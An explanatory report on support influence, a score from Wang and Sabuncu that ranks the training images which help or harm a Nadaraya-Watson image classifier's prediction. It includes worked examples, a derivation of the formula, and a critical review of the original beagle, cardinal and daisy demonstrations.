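# Support influence: finding the training images that help or harm an image classifier's prediction

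## What it means for a training image to help or harm a prediction

Some image classifiers predict by taking a weighted vote among labelled images. Support influence measures how much such a classifier's error on one image would change if one of the labelled images were removed from the vote. Wang and Sabuncu proposed it as a debugging tool in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (2022). When the classifier gets a photograph wrong, a user can rank the voting images by support influence to see which ones moved the prediction towards the right answer and which moved it away.

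The score belongs to a family of methods that explain a prediction by pointing to training examples. More familiar methods highlight the pixels in the photograph that the prediction depended on. Koh and Liang (2017) observed in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* that such explanations take the model as given and don't explain where it came from. An engineer can also act on training examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists the options: correct a wrong label, delete the example, or add new examples where the training set has nothing that supports the right answer.

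### From an image to a loss

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as 200 species of bird. It receives the image as a grid of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels. Many of the best classifiers are neural networks with two parts. The first, the feature extractor, turns the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, the image's features. In Wang and Sabuncu's experiments, this list has 128 entries. Training determines what each entry stands for by adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until the predictions on the training images are good. Every image's list has the same length, so we can measure the distance between any two lists.

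The second part, the head, turns the features into a probability for each class. Usually this is a fully connected head, which multiplies the features by further learned parameters to produce one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, fox and dog gives a photograph of a cat the scores 1.1, 1.2 and 0.1. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives about 3.00, 3.32 and 1.11, and divides each result by their sum, 7.43. The probabilities are then 0.40 for cat, 0.45 for fox and 0.15 for dog. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, so it mistakes the cat for a fox.

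The cat photograph is the query, the image whose prediction somebody wants to explain. "Cat" is its true label, and it has to come from outside the model, normally from a person who looked at the picture. With the true label in hand one can say how bad the prediction is, and the standard measure is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label:

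$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{true label})$$

For a probability of 0.40 the loss is 0.916. At 0.80 it would be 0.223, and at 0.04 it would be 3.219. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, states that the loss reaches zero only if the model predicts the true label with certainty, and becomes infinite if the model gives that label no probability.

The loss does not depend on how the remaining 0.60 is divided among the other classes. If fox and dog had 0.30 each, the prediction would be "cat", which is correct, and the loss would still be 0.916. So a change in the loss need not change the predicted class, or vice versa. The probabilities of all the classes must add up to 1. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that raising one softmax output automatically lowers the others. Anything that makes "fox" more probable for the cat photograph must therefore take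 that probability from other classes, possibly including "cat".

### Taking one image away

To define a training image's influence on a query, we start by asking what the loss on that query would be if the image had been absent from the training set. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces this idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who wrote of "case deletion diagnostics" in 1982. It is now usually called leave-one-out, and statisticians first wanted it for spotting outliers. Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example in which the points follow the line *y* = 2*x*, except for one at *x* = 5 whose *y* value is 1.2 instead of 10. This stray point shifts the least-squares line so much that it predicts every training value poorly. Deleting the point restores the fit.

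For a classifier, the leave-one-out score of a training image on a query is a subtraction:

$$\text{influence} = \text{loss without the image} - \text{loss with the image}$$

Suppose that removing a photograph of a tabby from the training set would lower the query's probability of "cat" from 0.40 to 0.35. The tabby is helpful because removing it would raise the loss from 0.916 to 1.050, giving it an influence of 1.050 − 0.916 = 0.134. If removing a photograph of a fox would instead raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.50, the fox is harmful because the loss would fall to 0.693. Its influence is 0.693 − 0.916 = −0.223.

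The loss is a practical measure because it captures effects too small to flip the prediction. One image among thousands will seldom change which class comes first, but it may well shift the probability of the true label by a hundredth, which changes the loss. *Under the Influence* (2026), a recent evaluation of influence methods, reports that most work in the area also uses the loss.

Whether a training image is helpful or harmful depends on the query, so nobody can tell from the training image alone. The fox photograph harms the prediction for one query, a cat that resembles a fox, but it may be sharp, typical and correctly labelled, and it probably helps with most fox queries. Only experiments can show whether harmful images are often mislabelled.

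Removing images one at a time can also miss the influence of near-duplicates. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of the same tabby, removing either one changes little because the other remains. Both get scores close to zero, even if removing the pair would sharply increase the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of a group of related examples tends to exceed the sum of their separate effects. A score near zero therefore shows that the model could do without that particular image, but it is weak evidence that images of that kind don't matter.

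### Which sign means helpful

With the subtraction in the order above, a positive value means that the training image helps the prediction, and a negative value means that it harms it. Wang and Sabuncu subtract in this order, and Hammoudeh and Lowd define leave-one-out influence the same way. Hammoudeh and Lowd also note that helpful examples are called proponents or excitatory examples, and harmful ones opponents or inhibitory examples. The rest of this report uses positive values for helpful images, even when a cited paper uses the opposite sign.

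In many papers, a positive score marks a harmful example. Koh and Liang's score, for instance, measures how the loss on a query changes when a training example counts for slightly more during training, so it is positive when the example raises the loss. Multiplying the score by −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, gives the effect of removing the example, and a positive value then marks a helpful one. Mucsányi and colleagues flip the sign of Koh and Liang's score in their textbook, explaining that people expect a high influence score to belong to an example that lowers the loss.

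*Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) keeps the original sign convention. It shows a handwritten 4 that the network read as a 2, along with the ten training images that most influenced the result. Six images with positive scores are 2s that look like the misread digit, and the paper calls them harmful. Three images with negative scores are 4s and are helpful. A reader who applied Wang and Sabuncu's convention to this figure would mistake the six harmful 2s for the images that most supported the right answer.

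It is easy to get the sign wrong. When Wang and Sabuncu summarise Koh and Liang's method, they write the score with its original sign but describe the score divided by *n* as the effect of removing an example, which is off by a minus sign. Their own definition doesn't depend on that passage, so their results are unaffected. Still, with any paper on influence, it is safest to ignore the word "positive" and check whether the score describes removing the training example or giving it more weight.

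### Two ways of being absent

The counterfactual is ambiguous because an image can be absent either from training or from the comparison that produces the prediction. The two have different consequences, so what we can learn from a list of helpful and harmful images depends on which kind of absence the score measures.

With a fully connected head, removing a training image can only mean leaving it out of training, because the head doesn't use the training images when it classifies a query. The images affect the prediction only through the parameters, so finding out what would have happened without one of them requires training again without it. MNIST, a small and widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so scoring them all would take 60,001 trained networks, including the original. Even then the scores would be noisy, because the starting values of the parameters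 and the order of the images involve chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that two networks with the same training data can differ noticeably on a given query. It can be hard to tell the effect of the missing image from this randomness without repeating the training many times and averaging. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls retraining for every example "typically computationally infeasible". Researchers therefore turned to parametric influence functions, which estimate the effect on the parameters without retraining.

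Wang and Sabuncu's classifier uses a Nadaraya-Watson (NW) head, which has no learned parameters. The head compares the query's features with those of a set of labelled images, the support set, and gives more weight to the images whose features are closer. The probability of "cat" is the total weight of the support images labelled "cat". An image can be removed from the support set without changing the feature extractor, and support influence measures the resulting change in the loss. In Wang and Sabuncu's words, the removal acts "directly on the prediction vector itself", whereas Koh and Liang's influence works through the parameters. Support influence requires no retraining, and it doesn't vary by chance because the same network gives the same features every time.

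The same image usually helps train the feature extractor and votes on predictions as part of the support set. Wang and Sabuncu draw the support set from the training data, and they use all of that data for their explanations. Removing a fox photograph from the vote leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so the photograph still affects the distances that the extractor measures. The score therefore measures the effect of leaving the photograph out of a single vote, not the effect of training the classifier without it.

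An image can count as helpful under one kind of absence and harmful under the other. In a vote, an image can only add to the share of its own class, so a cat photograph can never harm a prediction of "cat" or help a prediction of any other class. In training, an image can harm predictions of its own class. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many of the harmful training images for a test image of a 7 were themselves 7s. In their printed example, the model treated the two 7s as very different, and training on one lowered the probability it gave to the other being a 7. This would be hard to guess by looking at the digits, and a vote would have counted the training image as helpful.

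It is less clear how often the two disagree in practice. Koh and Liang concluded from the same experiment that closeness is a poor substitute for the effect of training, but they measured closeness between raw pixels, and features from a trained network may do better. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method by Jia and colleagues that passes all images through a pretrained network, then computes exact leave-one-out influence for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the training images closest to the query. Across several tasks, the method ranked training examples in much the same order as retraining did, with a small fraction of the computation. This is encouraging for ranking a whole dataset roughly by importance. It is weaker evidence about the effect of one image on one query, because a method can get the overall ranking mostly right and still mistake some helpful images for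 harmful ones, or the reverse.

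## How support influence is computed

The head in Wang and Sabuncu's classifier has no parameters of its own, so a short calculation turns the query's features into a probability for each class. Support influence can be derived from this calculation in a few lines of algebra.

### From distances to a prediction

The head is based on a rule that the statisticians Nadaraya and Watson each published in 1964. The rule predicts an unknown number by averaging the known numbers of other examples, giving closer examples more weight. Attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different words, follows the same formula, according to the chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* in *Dive into Deep Learning*.

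*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives the reason for weighting examples by distance. Ideally, examples whose labels differ from the query's would get little or no weight, but the query's label is what the rule has to predict. So the rule gives less weight to distant examples instead, on the assumption that nearby examples have similar labels. To make this more likely, Wang and Sabuncu measure distance between features and train the feature extractor to place images with the same label close together.

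The head starts from the features of the query, $g(x)$, and the features of each support image, $g(x_i)$. It takes the Euclidean distance between the two lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries:

$$d_i = \lVert g(x) - g(x_i) \rVert$$

Next it raises *e* to the power of minus this distance. The result is close to 1 for an image that nearly coincides with the query and close to 0 for a distant one. Dividing each result by the sum of all of them gives the weights, which therefore add up to 1:

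$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how fast the weight falls off with distance. The probability of a class is the total weight of the support images with that label. Wang's public code, *Nadaraya-Watson (NW) Head* (GitHub account alanqrwang), implements the whole head in four lines.

In this example, the query is a photograph of a beagle and the support set is five photographs of dogs. The breeds come from one of Wang and Sabuncu's published examples, but the numbers are invented. The temperature is 1.

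| Support image | Label | Distance | $e^{-\text{distance}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | beagle | 2.15 | 0.116 | 0.30 |
| B | beagle | 3.25 | 0.039 | 0.10 |
| C | walker hound | 2.00 | 0.135 | 0.35 |
| D | walker hound | 2.85 | 0.058 | 0.15 |
| E | redbone | 3.25 | 0.039 | 0.10 |

Each weight is the entry in the fourth column divided by the column's sum, 0.387. "Beagle" gets 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, "walker hound" gets 0.50 and "redbone" gets 0.10. The classifier predicts "walker hound", but the correct label is "beagle", so its loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.916.

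Only differences between distances affect the weights. C is 0.15 closer to the query than A, so its weight is $e^{0.15} \approx 1.16$ times A's. Adding 10 to all five distances would multiply every number in the fourth column by the same factor, which the division would cancel. A high weight therefore means that an image is closer to the query than the other support images are, though it may still be far away. For a photograph of a teapot, the five weights would still sum to 1 and the classifier would still predict a breed.

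The temperature controls how strongly the weights favor near images over far ones. Halving it to 0.5 would raise C's weight from 0.35 to 0.48 and cut B's from 0.10 to 0.04, while doubling it to 2 would move all five weights closer to 0.20. Wang and Sabuncu set it to 1 in their main experiments. Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu also left it at 1 in a follow-up, *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (2023), reasoning that the extractor can learn to produce the same effect during training. If larger distances would lower the loss, training can enlarge the features.

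Only the extractor is trained. At each training step, Wang and Sabuncu took a few training images as queries, drew a new random support set of ten images for each, computed the loss of the resulting votes and adjusted the extractor to lower it. The explanations use votes among thousands of images. Each training support set has to contain the query's class, since otherwise the true label gets probability zero. It also needs enough images of other classes for the extractor to learn to place them far from the query. In a test on 200 bird species that kept the total at 40 images per step, ten support images per query gave an error rate of 46.6 per cent, and two gave 58.2 per cent.

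### Removing one image from the vote

Suppose a user removes a support image with weight $w$. The extractor is unchanged, so the other images keep their distances to the query. Their weights stay in the same proportions to one another but now add up to $1 - w$. Dividing each weight by $1 - w$ brings the total back to 1.

Let $f$ be the probability of the true label before the removal. If the removed image has the true label, that class first loses $w$, and the division then scales up what remains. If the removed image has any other label, the true class keeps all its weight and simply gains from the scaling:

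$$f_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f - w}{1 - w} & \text{if the image has the true label} \\[2ex] \dfrac{f}{1 - w} & \text{if it has another label} \end{cases}$$

Support influence is the loss without the image minus the loss with it, which is $-\ln f_{\text{new}} + \ln f$, or $\ln(f/f_{\text{new}})$. Putting in the two cases gives the formula that Wang and Sabuncu derive in their appendix:

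$$I = \begin{cases} \ln \dfrac{f - fw}{f - w} & \text{if the image has the true label} \\[2ex] \ln (1 - w) & \text{if it has another label} \end{cases}$$

For the beagle query, $f$ is 0.40. Removing A leaves "beagle" with 0.10 out of 0.70, so its probability falls to 0.143 and the loss rises from 0.916 to 1.946. A's score is the difference, 1.030. Removing C leaves "beagle" with 0.40 out of 0.65, so its probability rises to 0.615 and the loss falls to 0.486. C's score is −0.431.

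| Removed image | Label | Weight | "Beagle" afterwards | "Walker hound" afterwards | "Redbone" afterwards | Support influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | beagle | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.143 | 1.030 |
| B | beagle | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.182 |
| C | walker hound | 0.35 | 0.615 | 0.231 | 0.154 | −0.431 |
| D | walker hound | 0.15 | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.118 | −0.163 |
| E | redbone | 0.10 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0 | −0.105 |

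The calculation uses only the query's true label and numbers that the head has already produced, so there is no need to run the network again. The function in the public code applies the formula to all support images at once in one line, and alanqrwang's comments above it state the same sign convention as this report.

### What the formula implies

The sign of the score depends only on whether the two labels match. For an image with the true label, $f - w$ is never larger than $f - fw$, because $f$ is at most 1, so the logarithm cannot be negative. For an image with another label, $1 - w$ is below 1, so the logarithm is always negative. A beagle photograph can therefore never harm a beagle query, and a user who knows the labels can tell in advance which images will score as helpful and which as harmful.

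Wang and Sabuncu prove in their appendix that a support image's score rises with its weight if it has the true label and falls with its weight otherwise. The most helpful image is therefore the closest one with the true label, and the most harmful is the closest one with any other label. A user could rank the helpful and harmful images by separating those with the true label from the rest and sorting each group by distance. The temperature cannot change the order within either group, because a closer image has a higher weight at every temperature.

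What the formula adds is the size of each effect. B and E have the same weight, 0.10, but B's score is 0.182 and E's is −0.105, so the "beagle" probability depends more on having B than on being rid of E. When the weights are small, there is a simpler way to see this. For small $w$, $\ln(1 - w)$ is close to $-w$, and the two cases become approximately

$$I \approx \frac{w(1-f)}{f} \qquad \text{and} \qquad I \approx -w$$

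With $f = 0.40$, a beagle photograph has about 1.5 times the effect of an equally weighted photograph of another breed. The approximation is close at a weight of 0.01, where the exact scores are 0.0153 and −0.0101. It underestimates A's score, giving 0.45 instead of 1.030, because removing A takes away most of the support for "beagle".

The factor $(1-f)/f$ also makes it risky to compare scores between queries. Suppose the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.95. A support image with that label and a weight of 0.10 then scores only 0.006, while an image of another class with half the weight scores −0.051. If the true label instead gets 0.05, an image with that label scores 0.213 even with a weight of only 0.01. This image scores higher than the first because its query has so little other support for the true label, not because it is a better example of its class. Adding up a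 query's scores doesn't help, because with small weights the helpful ones sum to about $1 - f$ and the harmful ones to about $-(1 - f)$, so the total is roughly zero whether or not the prediction was right.

Temperature also affects the size of the scores. In the beagle example, a temperature of 0.5 would leave the probability of "beagle" almost unchanged at 0.39, but A's score would rise from 1.030 to 1.867. At a temperature of 2, the probability would be 0.40 and the score 0.712. This matters because Wang and Sabuncu also tested temperature scaling, a standard technique that adjusts $\tau$ after training so that the probabilities better match how often the classifier is right. They tried 100 values between 0.5 and 3. The size of a score should therefore be reported with the temperature.

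A user who wants to correct a wrong prediction can't rely on the score alone. E, a redbone, has a negative score because removing it lowers the loss, but it didn't cause the mistake. Removing it scales up "walker hound" and "beagle" by the same factor, so "walker hound" stays ahead by a ratio of 5 to 4. To overturn a wrong prediction by removing one image, the user has to remove an image of the wrongly predicted class whose weight exceeds that class's lead over the true class. Here the lead is 0.10, so removing either C or D is enough.

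The formula also treats every support label as correct. If C is really a beagle that somebody labelled "walker hound" by accident, its score is still −0.431, the same as for a correctly labelled walker hound at that distance. Deleting the photograph would lower the loss by 0.431, but correcting the label would lower it by 0.629, because C's weight would move to "beagle" and raise that class's probability to 0.75. The user can't tell from a negative score whether to relabel C, delete it or leave it alone.

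The score is infinite if a support image is the only one with the true label, because $f$ then equals $w$ and removing the image leaves the true label with probability zero. Such an image ranks above every other helpful image, even if its weight is tiny. A harmful image cannot score below $\ln f$, which is −0.916 for the beagle query, because the loss cannot fall below zero.

How large the weights are in practice depends on how the extractor spreads out its features. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, put an NW final layer on models for tables of data such as patient records, and measured how many training examples effectively take part in a prediction. Their measure, perplexity, equals the number of examples if all have the same weight and is lower if a few dominate:

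$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i}$$

The five dogs have a perplexity of 4.4. On 55 datasets, with the sharpness of the weights chosen for accuracy, Miftachov and colleagues found perplexities of 11 to 29 per cent of the training set. They warn that even 10 per cent can be too many examples for a person to inspect. The bird dataset that Wang and Sabuncu used has nearly 6,000 training photographs, so 11 per cent would be about 660. The percentage may not carry over from tables of patient records to bird photographs. If it is roughly right, though, a list of the five most helpful and five most harmful images covers a small part of the vote, and removing any one of them would barely change the prediction.

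### Removing several images at once

A group of images is as easy to remove as one. If the group has a total weight of $W$, of which $W_y$ belongs to images with the true label, the same reasoning gives

$$I_{\text{group}} = \ln \frac{f(1 - W)}{f - W_y}$$

The group's score differs from the sum of the single scores. C and D score −0.431 and −0.163, which add up to −0.593 before rounding. Removing both raises the probability of "beagle" to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 and gives a group score of −0.693. This happens because removing C raises D's share of the remaining vote from 15 per cent to 0.15/0.65 = 23 per cent, so removing D then has a larger effect. Among images that all have the true label, or all have other labels, the joint effect always exceeds the sum of the single effects, which fits Hammoudeh and Lowd's general observation about related training examples. The difference is largest for the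 two beagles, A and B, whose single scores add up to 1.212, while removing both makes the loss infinite.

A helpful and a harmful image combine differently. The single scores of A and C sum to 0.599, but removing both images gives only 0.336. To find out what would happen without a batch of images, such as all photographs from one source, a user should therefore apply the group formula to the batch. The formula also covers a use that Wang and Sabuncu suggest for the head, restricting the support set to the classes that a query could plausibly belong to, because excluding a class removes all its images from the vote.

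Near-duplicates cause less trouble here than they do when someone retrains a model without one image. Suppose the support set contained a second, identical copy of C. Each copy would have a weight of 0.35/1.35 = 0.26 and a score of −0.300, and removing both would give a score of −0.731. Each copy's score stays nonzero while the other copy remains, because each adds its own weight to the vote. The individual scores still understate the pair's combined effect.

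The Shapley value is economists' standard method for dividing a joint effect among its contributors. For a training image, it is the average improvement in the prediction when the image is added to each subset of the other images, with a weight that depends on the subset's size. An image therefore gets credit for what it would contribute if its near-duplicates were absent. Direct calculation is difficult because the number of subsets doubles with every additional image. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) presents a faster method for classifiers that count the labels of the K nearest neighbours equally. It computes the exact Shapley values of all N training examples in a time roughly proportional to N.

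Weighted votes are harder because the total by which the weights are divided changes with every subset. Removing one image leaves a total of $1 - w$, but the Shapley value depends on the totals for all the subsets. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, round the weights to a limited number of levels, so many subsets share the same total and the algorithm can add up their contributions as a group. With five neighbours and 100,000 training points, this takes 8.5 seconds per query. They also cover classifiers scored by the share of the weight that goes to the correct class, which is the NW head's probability $f$ if every training image counts as a neighbour. In that case the running time grows with the cube of the number of images, so the method doesn't suit a full NW head with a large support set. Cross-entropy loss also wouldn't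 work as the measure of improvement, because every subset without a beagle would have an infinite loss.

Random sampling of subsets is the usual fallback. Lyu and Peng compared it with their exact values, using the same computing time for both. With ten queries, the agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) was 0.93 for 150 training points but only 0.34 for 100,000. Support influence has no sampling error because it considers a single subset, the full support set minus one image. However, it misses any effect the image would have when added to other subsets.

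### Choosing the support set

The scores depend on which images the vote includes, and the user can choose these after training without changing the extractor. Wang and Sabuncu tested four ways to choose them. Full mode uses the entire training set. Random mode draws a fixed number of images, *k*, from each class. Cluster mode applies *k*-means, an algorithm that sorts points into *k* groups around *k* centres, to each class's features separately, and uses the centres in place of the images. Closest cluster mode uses the *k* real training images whose features lie nearest to those centres.

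These are their accuracies with ResNet-18, a standard network, as the feature extractor and *k* = 1:

| Head and support set | Birds, 200 species | Dogs, 120 breeds |
|---|---|---|
| NW, full | 53.0% | 61.9% |
| NW, random | 48.6% | 54.7% |
| NW, cluster | 53.4% | 61.9% |
| NW, closest cluster | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| Fully connected | 50.2% | 62.6% |

One centre per class does as well as the full training set here, and one random image does clearly worse. On the bird dataset, a prediction took 7.8 milliseconds in full mode, 4.1 with one support image per class and 4.0 with a fully connected head. These times exclude computing and storing the support features. The gap was wider in the follow-up by Wang and colleagues, where classifying a whole test set of tissue scans took 10 minutes with an ordinary head, 2 hours in full mode and 2.2 hours in cluster mode. Most of the saving from cluster mode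 therefore depends on computing the centres once and reusing them for many queries.

A more basic problem with using cluster mode for explanations is that nobody can look at a cluster centre. The dog dataset has 12,000 training images, about 100 per breed, so with *k* = 1 the beagle centre is a list of 128 numbers that averages the features of about 100 beagle images. The training set may not have a photograph with exactly these features, and the extractor can't turn features back into a photograph. The formula still gives the centre a score, but a user can't check the centre's label or remove it from the training set.

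Closest cluster mode brings real photographs back into the vote but lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on both datasets. At *k* = 1 it still can't give useful scores, because each class has only one support image. For every query, the only image of the true class would have an infinite score, and the most harmful image would be the prototype of the other class closest to the query. Using more images per class avoids the infinite score, but most training images would still have no score because they aren't used in the vote. In random mode, the list would also change with every draw.

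Wang and Sabuncu restrict their explanations to full mode, which avoids these problems. They suggest making everyday predictions in cluster mode and switching to full mode for the few queries that look suspicious. The two modes are about equally accurate overall, but they can disagree on a particular photograph. If cluster mode made the mistake, the user should first check that full mode makes the same one. Otherwise the list of harmful images explains a prediction that cluster mode never made.

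Two results from the follow-up by Wang and colleagues show how the make-up of the support set can affect the score. The first concerns unequal classes. Other things being equal, a class with more support images gets more total weight, and benign lesions far outnumber melanomas in their skin-lesion dataset. Wang and colleagues gave both classes the same number of support images, which changes $f$ and every weight, and therefore every score. This balanced version was less accurate when the test images were mostly benign, and more accurate when the researchers removed enough benign test images to reverse the proportions.

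Their second result is for a vote among only the 20 training images nearest to the query. This vote was about as accurate as the best modes, though its accuracy usually varied more between trained networks. The simple formula for support influence doesn't work for this vote. If a user removes one of the 20 from the training set, the twenty-first nearest image replaces it, and the replacement's label and weight both affect the result. And if none of the 20 belongs to the true class, the loss is infinite before any image is removed, so subtracting from it gives no meaningful score. Full mode avoids both problems as long as every class has training images.

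### What is exact about the score

Wang and Sabuncu state that support influence requires no approximation and does not assume convexity or differentiability. A presentation of the paper in the magazine Computer Vision News (2023) calls the score "exact and computationally efficient" and contrasts it with influence for a fully connected head, which requires approximations and convexity. The derivation confirms the claim about the score itself. The score is computed with a subtraction, a division and a logarithm, and it equals the true change in the loss, up to rounding error.

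The older method relies on convexity because it deals with the effects of training. If the training loss is strictly convex, its graph over the possible parameter settings is shaped like a bowl, and training finds the single lowest point. Koh and Liang use the bowl's slope and curvature at that point to estimate how far it would move if one training image counted for slightly more. A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped, so the estimate can be wrong. Support influence doesn't need this estimate because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

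The comparison therefore favours support influence less than it seems to. Koh and Liang approximate what would happen if training had gone differently, which is hard to compute, while support influence is exact only for an easier question. The effect of different training is no easier to compute for an NW classifier, because its extractor is also a neural network.

Anyone can also compute support influence exactly from the features of a network with a fully connected head, by using them to hold a vote among the training images. But the scores would describe a vote that the network never used, since its predictions come from the learned head. In the NW classifier, the vote is the prediction, so the scores describe changes in the prediction itself. Wang and Sabuncu also found that features from a network with a fully connected head suit a vote less well than features trained for the NW head,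 with fewer of the ten training images closest to a query sharing its label.

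## Beagle, cardinal and daisy: the original demonstrations

An exact influence score is of little use if the classifier is poor, so Wang and Sabuncu compared the NW head with a fully connected head before they turned to explanations. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. Their discussion of support influence then centres on one photograph each of a beagle, a cardinal and a barbeton daisy.

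### How good the classifier is

Wang and Sabuncu posted the first version of the paper in December 2022. It covers four datasets whose classes look alike: 200 bird species, 120 dog breeds, 102 kinds of flower and 100 types of aircraft. The February 2023 revision adds CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 tiny training images in 100 everyday classes, and iNaturalist, which has 500,000 training images of 10,000 species. The flower dataset is the smallest, with 20 training images per class.

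Wang and Sabuncu trained each network three times, starting from random weights, so the networks had to learn every feature from a few thousand photographs. Both feature extractors, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, were small for their time. More recent work often starts from a large pretrained network. For example, in *ComFe*, Mannix et al. (2025) put an interpretable head on a pretrained vision transformer and leave the transformer unchanged. The results below are therefore a weak guide to how an NW head would perform on a current feature extractor.

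A classifier is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Yun, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Class-wise Predictions via Self-knowledge Distillation*, whose network set-up Wang and Sabuncu followed, compute it by sorting the test predictions into 20 bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the accuracy and the average confidence, and they then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

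$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 per cent of them right, and makes 400 with an average confidence of 0.55 and gets 50 per cent of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 per cent.

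These are the results for ResNet-18, with the whole training set as the support set for the NW head:

| Dataset | Error, NW | Error, fully connected | Calibration error, NW | Calibration error, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 46.98% | 49.77% | 3.3% | 20.2% |
| Dogs | 38.07% | 37.42% | 4.3% | 16.0% |
| Flowers | 42.97% | 47.00% | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Aircraft | 39.93% | 49.41% | 9.2% | 24.6% |

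The fully connected network classified about half of the birds correctly. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 70 per cent. Calibration matters for support influence because a confidently wrong network inflates the scores of its helpful images.

The NW head isn't better calibrated on every dataset. On CIFAR-100 it had a higher error than the fully connected head (27.58 per cent against 26.86) and a higher calibration error (17.7 per cent against 15.4). On the other datasets, a standard correction called temperature scaling removes most of the NW head's advantage. With temperature scaling, the fully connected network's calibration error on birds drops from 20.2 to 2.7 per cent, while an NW head in cluster mode reaches 2.5. On aircraft the fully connected network has the lower calibration error, at 4.4 per cent against 5.2. Label smoothing, which trains the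 network towards a probability of about 0.9 for the true label instead of 1, leaves a much wider gap on birds, 15.8 per cent against 2.1. But temperature scaling takes little computation and needs no retraining, so calibration alone is a weak reason to choose an NW head.

The accuracy gain on birds may be partly due to a weak baseline. Yun and colleagues trained a fully connected ResNet-18 from scratch on almost the same schedule and got an error of 46.00 per cent, slightly below the NW head's. Their fully connected networks also beat both of Wang and Sabuncu's heads on dogs (36.29 per cent error) and CIFAR-100 (24.71 per cent error). When Yun and colleagues added a penalty that pushes a network towards similar predictions for two images of the same class, the bird error fell to 33.28 per cent, a far larger change than Wang and Sabuncu got from switching heads. The safest conclusion is that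 an NW head is about as accurate as an ordinary one. Full mode takes about twice as long per prediction, but this hardly matters when debugging a few queries.

Wang and Sabuncu tested how many of a query's ten nearest support images share its label. As expected, the NW head did better than the fully connected head, because its training pulls images with the same label together. A fully connected head needs only features from which it can compute the right scores, so two beagles can both get a high beagle score while lying far apart. The test confirms that training the NW head had the intended effect on distances, but it doesn't show whether looking at the ten images helps a person understand the prediction.

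### The three queries

For each query, Wang and Sabuncu printed the five support images with the highest support influence and the five with the lowest.

The most helpful images for the beagle are other beagles that resemble it, and the harmful ones include redbones and walker hounds. The formula allows only beagles to be helpful, so the harmful images are more informative, since they show which other breeds come closest. Both breeds are hounds. Walker hounds usually have a beagle's patches of black, white and brown, but redbones have a plain reddish coat, so coat pattern alone probably doesn't explain the list. An engineer could conclude that the network needs more help with hounds than with, say, poodles. A table of the breeds the classifier most often confuses would support the same conclusion for the whole test set, but the list also identifies particular photographs, which the engineer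 can check for wrong labels or odd framing.

The classifier misclassified the cardinal image. When Wang and Sabuncu ranked its support images by weight, the top of the list was a mix of the two classes the model was confusing. Ranking by support influence put the cardinals in the helpful row and the other species in the harmful row. This second display is easier to read, but it shows the same images, and sorting the first display by label would also have separated them. *SIC* (2025), a paper on a later classifier that builds on the NW head, describes the head's explanations as the support images with the most influence on the probabilities.

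The two rows can also make a prediction look closer than it was. In full mode the support set always contains cardinals, so five of them will appear as the most helpful images even when the network places the query far from them. For this cardinal, the weights show that the wrong prediction was close, because both classes rank at the top. Without the weights, a user could not tell this case from one where the true class had almost no support.

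The classifier also got the barbeton daisy wrong. Sunflowers had the highest weights among the support images because the network measured them as most similar to the query, and they were the most harmful. The most helpful images were barbeton daisies of other colours.

### Does the network rely on colour and shape?

Wang and Sabuncu conclude from the daisy example that "it is evident that the model is using the shape and color". A page earlier, they write that the sunflowers ranked highest "possibly due to the similarity in color and shape", which is more cautious and fits the evidence better.

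The pictures show that the network placed the sunflowers closer to the query than the barbeton daisies, but not why. People notice colour and shape when they compare flowers, but the query and the sunflowers may also share a leafy background, a camera angle, or the fraction of the frame that the flower fills. Any of these could have brought their features closer together. Shape is a weaker explanation than colour because barbeton daisies and sunflowers both have a ring of petals around a round centre, so the helpful images have much the same shape as the query. That might explain why both kinds of flower are near the query, but not why the sunflowers are nearer.

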